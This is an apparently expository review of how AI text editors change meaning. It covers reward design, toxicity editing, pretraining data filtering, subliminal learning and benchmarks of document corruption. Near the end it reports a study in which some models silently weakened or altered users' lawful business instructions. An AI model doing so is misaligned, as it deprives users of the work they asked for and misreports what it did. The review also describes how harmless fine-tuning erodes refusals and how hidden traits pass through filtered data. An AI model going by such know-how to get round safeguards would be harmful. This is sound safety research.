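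The similarity threshold is loose, however, because the team set it so that about 99% of human edits in IteraTeR would pass. If those edits included the ones labelled as meaning-changed, which make up 22% of the hand-labelled sample, at least 95% of the meaning-changed edits must also pass. In Frias's tests of other embedding models, similarity often stayed high when an edit reversed an instruction, and this model may well have the same weakness.

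The reward can also favour models that edit too little. Suppose a model leaves an insult in place and only changes "i" to "I". Its one edit passes, so H is 1, and if A is 0.2 the reward is 0.6. Another model proposes four edits, of which two pass, so H is 0.5. It raises A to 0.6, but its reward is only 0.55.

### What keeping the point cost

The team tested the systems on 225 inappropriate arguments. The baselines came from an earlier project that trained Alpaca, an older model, to rewrite whole arguments, using rewards that gave different weights to appropriateness and similarity. In the table, similarity to the original is a BERTScore for the whole argument, and the last column gives the share of arguments that the classifier labeled appropriate after editing.

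| System | Human-like edits | Similarity to the original | Now appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, rewarded for appropriateness only | 11% | 0.19 | 72% |
| Alpaca, equal weights | 23% | 0.44 | 55% |
| Alpaca, more weight on similarity | 48% | 0.83 | 29% |
| Llama without this training | 54% | 0.71 | 40% |
| Llama, rewarded for appropriateness only | 32% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Llama, similarity check only | 35% | 0.38 | 77% |
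| Llama, all checks except similarity | 51% | 0.55 | 67% |
| Llama, all three checks | 67% | 0.74 | 42% |
| Llama, all three checks, after 11 rounds | 38% | 0.50 | 66% |
| GPT-5 with the same prompt | 62% | 0.63 | 62% |

With all three checks in the reward, the classifier still labeled 130 of the 225 arguments inappropriate. Dropping the similarity check raised the share of appropriate arguments from 42% to 67%.

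The similarity check alone did not preserve the argument's meaning. When it was the only check, 95% of edits passed, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell to 0.38. Small edits that are each acceptable can add up to a different text.

The full training made only four more arguments appropriate than Llama did without it. It mainly increased the share of human-like edits, but the checks that define "human-like" were also part of the reward, the same problem as with RewriteLM's entailment scores. Human raters saw a smaller difference, giving the trained model's edits 4.41 on a five-point scale for similarity in meaning and the untrained model's 4.29. Of the four qualities they rated, only fluency improved by a statistically significant amount.

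Ziegenbein and colleagues also fed the edited arguments back into the model for up to 11 rounds. More of them became appropriate, but their similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to 0.50, which the paper calls "meaning drift". The similarity check compares each sentence only with the previous round's version, so it can't detect how far the text has moved from the original.

Even so, when three native speakers compared four versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, they ranked the version from round 11 first 82% of the time. They weren't asked whether the original writer would still agree with it. Drift alone can't explain their preference, because the Alpaca version with equal weights drifted even further from the originals and usually came last.

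### Edits that replaced the writer's claim

The paper prints some of the edits that human raters scored lowest, so these examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The clearest cases of replaced meaning come from the Alpaca baseline, which changed "This is no different." into a claim that the government requires women who run for office to undergo screening for certain conditions. It also changed a sentence about ways to avoid abortion into one about thousands of people waiting to adopt a baby. Neither original sentence is offensive by itself, so a model trained to remove harm mainly added claims the writer hadn't made.

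Llama without the extra training turned a list of sensible habits, such as exercising and not running with scissors, into a statement that the law shouldn't force people to follow them. That may be what the writer meant, but the original sentence contains nothing about the law.

The fully trained model makes such mistakes too. One writer complained that some children "don't understand anything expect physical education", presumably meaning "except". The model changed this to "may not understand the value of expect physical education". The writer meant that physical education is the only thing these children understand, but the edit suggests they don't appreciate it. The model also changed "bad shit will still happen to you" to "bad shit still experience", which keeps the swear word but is ungrammatical.

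Better models would avoid most of these errors, but they would not solve the harder problem of texts whose main point is offensive. Removing the word "idiots" from the complaint about the council leaves the complaint about the library intact. But if someone writes that members of some religion should not be allowed to vote, no rewording can keep the claim and make it acceptable. An editor has to keep the claim, refuse to edit the text, or attribute a different opinion to the writer. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that highly inappropriate content may require large changes in meaning.

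They recommend that a person review every suggestion. Their design makes this fairly easy because the writer can accept or reject each edit separately. They also worry about "tone policing", in which software suppresses passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing, and warn that someone could deliberately train a model to make arguments inappropriate by reversing the reward.

### EdiText can add toxicity as well as remove it

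Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report what happens in both directions in *EdiText*. Their system is a diffusion model, which generates text by starting from noise and gradually removing it:

1. An encoder turns the source text into a block of numbers, x₀.
2. A program mixes x₀ with random noise ε, giving xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε.
3. The model removes the noise step by step, guided by a label for the kind of text the user wants, such as toxic or non-toxic.
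4. A decoder turns the numbers back into words.

The user chooses the starting step t, up to 250. As t rises, αₜ falls, so less of the source survives and the label has more influence. Lee and colleagues trained one model on toxic and non-toxic answers to questions, then used it to edit 1,000 held-out examples in each direction. Below, overlap is a score from 0 to 100 for the word sequences that the source and the edited text share, and toxicity is the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

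| Starting step | Removing toxicity: overlap | Toxicity | Adding toxicity: overlap | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 0.810 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 125 | 72.9 | 0.813 | 71.3 | 0.005 |
| 150 | 58.8 | 0.790 | 58.1 | 0.015 |
| 175 | 34.7 | 0.576 | 37.5 | 0.103 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 0.105 | 10.0 | 0.553 |
| 225 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.851 |

When the output kept more than half of the overlap, its toxicity barely changed. When toxicity fell to about 0.1, almost none of the original wording was left. A good polite version might also use different words, so low overlap doesn't prove the meaning is gone, but at 0.9 the model is probably writing a new text.

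A second method starts from pure noise and supplies the source text as a hint during the early steps. It reached a toxicity of 0.117 with an overlap of 14.9, about twice the overlap at nearly the same toxicity. Combining the methods further improved the trade-off between toxicity and overlap.

EdiText's advantage over other systems depends on the measure. Judged by toxicity and overlap together, Qwen2.5, a general language model with half a billion parameters, did better than EdiText's first method. Qwen2.5 reduced toxicity to 0.347 with an overlap of 31.1, while EdiText's first method still had a toxicity of 0.576 at an overlap of 34.7. EdiText did better on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where tokens differ. This is a poor measure for editing, because inserting one word near the start shifts every token after it.

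The same operation adds toxicity when given the other label. Lee and colleagues start with a polite reply that calls something "a valid concern" and thanks the other person for raising it. From step 200, the model changes "a valid concern" to "a terrible idea" and the thanks to "Shame on you for bringing it up." It keeps much of the sentence in between, about considering things before making a decision, but reverses the verdict. With one setting of the second method, the output adds an attack on Muslims, whom the source never mentions.

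When asked to make harmless text toxic, Qwen2.5 produced text that scored only 0.002 for toxicity. It may have learned to avoid toxic text before anyone used it as an editor, or it may have been bad at the task.

Filtering edit pairs would not have helped with EdiText, which learns from separate toxic and non-toxic texts instead. Leaving toxic examples out of the training for generation might help, and is possible in principle because removing toxicity only requires the model to generate non-toxic text. The encoder would still have to represent toxic input. Lee and colleagues don't test this, but their ethics statement warns that people could use the system to produce hateful content or to get around the safety training of other models.

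### OpenAI's rule for text that the user supplies

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an exception for offensive text that a user supplies. A model should translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct the grammar of such text, even if it would refuse to write it. The model may only use material from the user's text, and must not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for harmful activities.

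This is close to a rule of meaning preservation, but OpenAI claims less for it than CoEdIT does. The company argues that the extra risk is minimal because the user already has the text and other tools can check its spelling or translate it. The rule addresses harm that the model adds, and OpenAI leaves much of the harm already in the text to other measures, such as blocking certain requests and monitoring accounts for unusual activity.

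The exception never applies to sexual content involving minors, but it seems to apply to hateful content, which OpenAI appears to treat as sensitive rather than prohibited outright. Oddly, if a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write it without the exclusion, but if the user pastes in a finished advertisement with the exclusion and asks for a grammar check, the model can apparently keep it.

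Grammar can also be hard to separate from content. For example, a missing comma might make a step in dangerous instructions ambiguous. Adding the comma would fix the grammar, but it would also clarify the instructions, which the rule forbids.

OpenAI's argument about minimal risk is convincing for someone who wants a translation of a threat they have received, but less so for the scam message. The scammer already has the text but not a fluent version of it, and a basic spell-checker may not make a clumsy message sound as if it came from a bank. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much this matters. Its usage policies ban scams, but it acknowledges that scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards. A bank employee and a scammer could paste in the same sentence about a suspended account. The model should refuse if the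 user reveals an illicit purpose.

According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, organising it around five values and changing some default behaviours, so the rule on supplied text may have changed too. Two of the values, faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, conflict when a user wants a faithful edit of a hateful text.

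### Why refusing has costs too

Many people handle offensive text for good reasons, and a model that refused to process any of it would be useless to them, though it would also deny scammers and propagandists some help. OpenAI mentions content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. A moderator may need a translation of a threat, and a researcher may need to sort thousands of abusive messages by type. The projects by Ziegenbein and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also depend on models that accept offensive input, since a model can't make an insulting argument more polite if it refuses to process it.

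Softening the text without telling the user could be worse than refusing. If a model translating for a moderator turns "I know where you live and I will hurt you" into "I am very angry with you", the moderator will probably leave the sender's account open. After a refusal, the moderator at least knows that they need another translator.

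## How far selecting training data controls a pretrained model

CoEdIT and RewriteLM selected examples for fine-tuning, but by that stage a model has already learned most of what it knows. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of general text. If CoEdIT's 82,000 pairs average 60 tokens each, they contain about 5 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models of a comparable size on 550 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many.

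A clean set of edit pairs therefore can't fully determine what an editing model does. If the pretraining data often included phrases like "will close in March", the model may still add a month to a sentence, even after fine-tuning on pairs that never add one. Users can also ask for things the pairs don't cover. CoEdIT's pairs show how to respond to "Fix the grammar", but not to "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour". The response to the letter request depends mostly on the pretrained model and any safety training.

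### Removing a subject before pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make it possible to release a model's weights without giving everyone access to knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Refusals offer little protection here, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The team therefore removed documents about the subject before pretraining and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter works in two steps:

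1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass.
2. A small classifier reads the others and removes those that seem to be about the unwanted subject and not just ordinary biology.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

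The team measured the effect with questions about related but harmless biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense stayed close to those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

The ignorance also lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a harmful subject.

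*DETER* (2026) reports that filtering is far less durable. In a model with about a billion parameters, filtering out medical text stopped making a difference after only 100,000 tokens of further training on medical papers. The results may not conflict, because *DETER* measures how well the model predicts the text of such papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up their vocabulary and style. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* depend on particular facts. Whether filtering counts as resistant to further training therefore depends a lot on the test.

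Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further on the subject and given an abstract in the prompt.

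An editing model always has the relevant text in its prompt, so it can make dangerous instructions clearer even if pretraining taught it nothing about them. The finding that filtering's effects survive further training is more likely to apply to editing models. If a team fine-tunes a filtered model on grammar corrections, the missing knowledge probably won't return, since training on Wikipedia text didn't restore it.

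### Why a habit is harder to filter out than a subject

Filtering pretraining data seems to work less well on habits, such as adding unsupported details, than on knowledge. Two earlier projects removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them. A model can be toxic, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

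By this reasoning, adding a month to the clinic sentence is close to the worst possible target for a pretraining filter, because the model needs to know only the names of the months to make this edit, and no developer would remove those from the pretraining data.

Clean edit pairs, however, are also examples of revising a text without adding anything, so fine-tuning on them can weaken the habit even though the information about the months is still in the model. The experiments with filtered restaurant descriptions and biographies suggest that this can work. But a weakened habit could return with more fine-tuning, for instance when a customer adapts the editor to the company's own documents.

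### A preference that survives a check for faithfulness

Training data can also change a model in ways that no reader of the data would notice. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on what was left. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They called this subliminal learning, and found that broader misbehaviour could spread in the same way, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

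Their theory explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a small change d gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights alters the model's outputs for some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training penalises the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by

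s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a positive step size. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore usually moves slightly towards the teacher, and never away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the product could be negative.

The argument covers a single training step, but fine-tuning takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognise digits. Another copy, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student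 recognised 55% of real digits, against 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each update that also helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

Gisler and colleagues ran an experiment closer to text editing. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They then filtered the paraphrases strictly for preserved meaning. Another model scored each one for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word related to the animal.

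They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, it chose dolphins 19 points more often and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The increase for dolphins was almost as large (18 points) when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins. Nobody checked a random sample of the paraphrases by hand, so subtle differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

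A student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model, but a shared base usually helps a lot. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences from related and unrelated teachers. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared base did not help consistently when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but a developer who trains on finished edit pairs doesn't use those probabilities.

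The effect seems to be real but easy to disrupt, and researchers disagree about how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect did not occur with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

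This is a minor worry for most editing models. When language teachers or Wikipedia editors wrote the revisions, there is no model whose traits could spread through them. It matters more when a model wrote the targets, as in RewriteLM, especially if that model shares a base with the one being trained. Even then, these experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and they don't show that a model's habit of inventing facts can spread through paraphrases that contain no invented facts. A cautious developer could have an unrelated model write the pairs, or test the writing model for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest that such tests may still work where inspecting the text fails.

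### Losing refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Safety training teaches many language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this even if the examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' responses to 330 prohibited requests. The share of responses given the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second general dataset had a similar effect.

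Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, showed that the amount of data and the method of fine-tuning make a big difference. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning method | Alpaca examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| Full | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| Full | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0 |
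| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3 |

The alarming results in the rows for full fine-tuning came from training that was clearly too aggressive. Guessing on the knowledge test gives a score of 25, so the model trained on 5,000 examples had lost nearly everything the test measures, and a developer would probably notice. The last row is more worrying in practice because that model would seem fine in ordinary use. It lost only three points of general knowledge but gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the harmful requests. CoEdIT's training set is about sixteen times larger than 5,000 examples.

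Other experiments found less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA and tracked how well each one learned its task. On tasks with checkable answers, such as school maths, harmful responses generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished with about the same rate of harmful responses as before training, and only the smallest model's rate rose on average.

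They also found that automatic judges can misjudge narrowly trained models. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge called many of these answers unsafe. A judge could make a similar mistake with an editing model that responded to a harmful request by correcting its punctuation.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overrides a model's tendency to refuse without erasing it. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Starting the response with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe responses, from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version with extra safety training.

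This may be why a few examples of refusals can repair the damage. In the same experiments, 10 refusals were enough after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data worked less well for Qi and colleagues. They added 1,000 to Alpaca, and 22.1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were still harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that added safety examples don't reliably preserve refusals, and that models easily lose formulaic refusals in later fine-tuning, so a repair with 10 examples may not last if someone fine-tunes the model again.

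Developers can also change the training method. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that largely preserves refusals while the model learns school maths, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts methods for stopping models from forgetting earlier tasks. Filtering the data is less promising. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can't easily catch the examples that weaken refusals, because nothing in them is toxic.

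None of these experiments used edit pairs, so the size of the effect for editing models is unknown. FLAN-T5 probably never learned to refuse requests, so it has no refusals to lose, but a newer editor built on a chat model could lose them. Filtering out meaning-changing edits wouldn't prevent this, because even a faithful grammar correction is an example of doing what the user asked. The developer would have to test the finished editor on harmful requests, including ones unrelated to editing.

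### Filtering pretraining documents or edit pairs

Despite these limits, there are good reasons to select data, one being that it takes little computation. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computation that went into training, and checking 82,000 edit pairs with an entailment model takes much less. The selection is also easy to inspect, because anyone with the data can read a sample of what the filter removed and kept, whereas it is much harder to tell from a model's weights what the model has learned.

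| | Filter on pretraining documents | Filter on edit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Teams that pretrain a model | Anyone who fine-tunes one |
| What it looks for | A subject, often recognisable from its vocabulary | A difference in meaning between two texts |
| What it can prevent | Learning the subject at all | Learning a habit from these pairs |
| What it can't control | Information in the prompt | Knowledge and habits from pretraining |

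Filtering works best when the unwanted content is easy to identify. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a pretraining filter that caught 98% of its targets, although only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. The IteraTeR classifier had the same precision but missed far more of its targets. The pretraining filter's false positives were tolerable because it removed little more than 8% of the data in total. A developer with a few thousand good edit pairs can't accept such a high share of false positives.

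Filters at both stages also remove good material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards harmless text too. Discarding whole edit pairs has the same problem. One alternative is to confine the unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training and then delete those weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this can work even when the labels identify only half of the harmful examples.

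The content also has to be absent from every stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the main pretraining data and the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered the pretraining data and then added separate safety training. A small team that fine-tunes an editing model rarely has any say over pretraining, but it can compare base models before choosing one by asking each to fix the grammar of the same few hundred sentences and counting how often each one adds something.

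## How general-purpose models change meaning when used as editors

Many people edit text by pasting it into a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and asking for a revision, rather than using a dedicated editing model such as CoEdIT. Users can't inspect these models' training data, so they don't know how many meaning-changing edits it contains or whether anyone filtered them out. Studies of general-purpose models therefore don't test whether filtering works. They measure how much the models change meaning when no filter is known to have been applied, and some also examine another remedy, checking each edit after the model makes it.

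### Student essays revised by three models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions.

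| Name in the paper | Instruction |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

One of the grammar edits reversed the student's reasoning. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now counts against its conclusion. Claude also dropped the "perhaps" and added a claim that the transition would last until production costs fall.

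GPT-5 mini made a different kind of mistake when it invented causes for a real accident. A student's essay opened with friends hitting a tree on a "windy and slippery road" and didn't say what caused the crash. When asked for a general revision, the model made the road icy and blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment and a lapse of attention. The students were writing for a local newspaper's opinion page, where this would have been an invented accusation against a real driver.

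The model's grammar edit of the same essay was milder but still went beyond grammar. The student wrote that self-driving cars would be electric, and the model made the claim more cautious by changing it to "if self-driving cars are electric". It also added a closing sentence about risks and uncertainties.

The student's own revision changed the essay far more than the grammar edit did. It added a thesis that society should not popularise self-driving cars and a new argument about lost jobs. These changes aren't distortions, because the student decided to make them. A program that compares only the two texts can't determine who wanted a change.

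### How much of the shift comes from the request

Abdulhai and colleagues measured such changes across all the essays by converting each draft into an embedding and looking at how far the revision had moved it. The students' revisions moved their essays by small amounts in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction. The researchers conclude in their abstract that models significantly alter the meaning even when they are given expert feedback and asked to make only grammar edits.

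The appendix gives a less alarming picture of ordinary grammar requests. These are the shifts for the grammar instruction:

| Model | Without expert feedback | With expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

Claude's shift without feedback was 0.010. The feedback roughly tripled the shift for the other two models because the experts had commented on the students' claims, evidence and reasoning as well as their wording. Those comments conflict with a request to fix only the grammar, and some of the models' changes were ones the expert had recommended. Most people who ask for a grammar check don't attach a teacher's comments, so the figures without feedback are closer to what they should expect.

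The result for "minimal" edits has a similar problem. Abdulhai and colleagues describe these as edits that make only necessary corrections, but the model was told to rewrite the essay at a similar length. With another embedding model, and without feedback, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.240 for this instruction and 0.051 for grammar. This difference would be expected if the model followed its instructions. Completion and expansion require new content, so large shifts there are even weaker evidence of distortion.

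Embedding distance also can't distinguish a change in argument from a change in style. The models replaced personal language with formal language, which could move many essays in the same direction without changing any claims. A small shift doesn't prove that an edit was safe either, since Frias found that similarity often stays high when an edit reverses an instruction. The most useful figure would be the share of grammar edits that changed a claim. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

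In a trial, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five, chosen at random, worked without a model, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to 51%, for example, would be about this large.

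The trial is weaker evidence than it seems because participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The trial is also mostly about generating text, and participants who used the model for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. Heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so user satisfaction is not good evidence that an edit is faithful.

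### Grammar correction that goes too far

*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to an ordinary grammar check. It used 450 learner essays from Write & Improve that experts had already corrected with as few changes as possible. GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar of the same essays without being told to limit its edits, and a system built for minimal corrections was also run on them. Another model then guessed each writer's native language, choosing from nine languages or "other".

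| Version of the essay | Word error rate against the experts' version | Native language guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 13.0% | 88.9% |
| Minimal-edit system | 9.7% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct the grammar | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to paraphrase | 54.2% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o mini's corrections were about twice as far from the experts' version as the uncorrected essays were. The extra changes weren't necessarily errors. For instance, in a sentence about learners, GPT-4o mini wrote "look for online methods" where the experts' version has "search for an online method". But the paraphrase of that sentence changes learning English to improving "their skills", which leaves out what they are learning.

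The guesses about native language show how much of the writer's phrasing survived, not how much of the meaning did. GPT-4o mini's corrections still scored 0.924 out of 1 on BERTScore when compared with the experts' version. Uluslu and colleagues take this as a sign that the meaning mostly survived, but BERTScore is poor at detecting small factual changes.

The minimal-edit system did better than the general-purpose model at leaving text alone. This fits the idea that models learn to make fewer edits from training examples that contain few edits, but the two systems differ in many other ways. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and a prompt that asked for the fewest possible changes might have narrowed the gap.

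### What happens after 20 edits

Small errors matter more when someone asks for many edits in a row and doesn't read the document in between. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, fiction, crystallography and music notation. They needed a way to find errors without paying experts to write a correct answer for every task, so they used edits that can be undone:

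1. The model carries out an instruction, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model carries out the reverse instruction, which here is to merge the files back into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program compares the result with the original document. A perfect editor would return the same content.
4. The model continues from its own result with another pair of instructions, up to ten pairs or 20 edits.

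The comparison depends on the type of document. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. This is much better than the character comparison used for DELIteraTeR, which would treat the change to 800 g as the smaller one.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the three best and one older model. The last column gives the share of runs with what the paper calls a critical failure, a drop of at least 10 points in the score during a single pair of edits.

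| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

After 20 edits, document scores fell by an average of 25% for the three best models and about 50% across all 19 models. These figures don't measure the share of words that were wrong. A recipe that lost all its tips but was otherwise perfect would score 80, though the loss wouldn't matter to someone who never reads the tips.

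Critical failures caused about 80% of the total loss, so a typical document stayed almost intact through several edits and then was seriously damaged in one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder to notice than deletions.

Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing unrelated files from the prompt raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving four GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by about 6 points on average, although the setup was basic. Someone who wants a long report edited would probably get better results by submitting it in short sections, without unrelated files.

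These tasks are harder than correcting grammar. Splitting, merging and sorting content caused more damage than local changes, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of how models handle a request to fix commas. The method can also miss errors. If a model converted a ledger into euros at the wrong rate and later converted it back at the same wrong rate, the final amounts would match the originals.

In May 2026, after the paper had attracted a lot of attention, the same Microsoft Research team published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. *Further Notes* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and points out that commercial products can reduce the losses with verification steps and specialised tools. This qualification is fair, but it supports checking edits, since the products need those steps to make up for the model.

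### Newer models and silent changes

Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. Laban and colleagues note that the score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then, which probably lose less of the original content.

However, a more capable model won't necessarily do only what the user asked. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions in its draft without telling the user.

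| Model | Requests silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The two Claude models are among the most capable available, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, and 75.4% of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment. A model's account of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence about the cause, but these replies are consistent with the pattern.

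The test covers drafting, so the rates may be quite different when a user supplies a finished text. Still, if a user pastes in a contract with a 5% penalty for late payment and asks for clearer wording, a model with this tendency might add "where reasonable", which would read well but weaken the user's claim to the penalty.

### How rewriting a claim affects its verification

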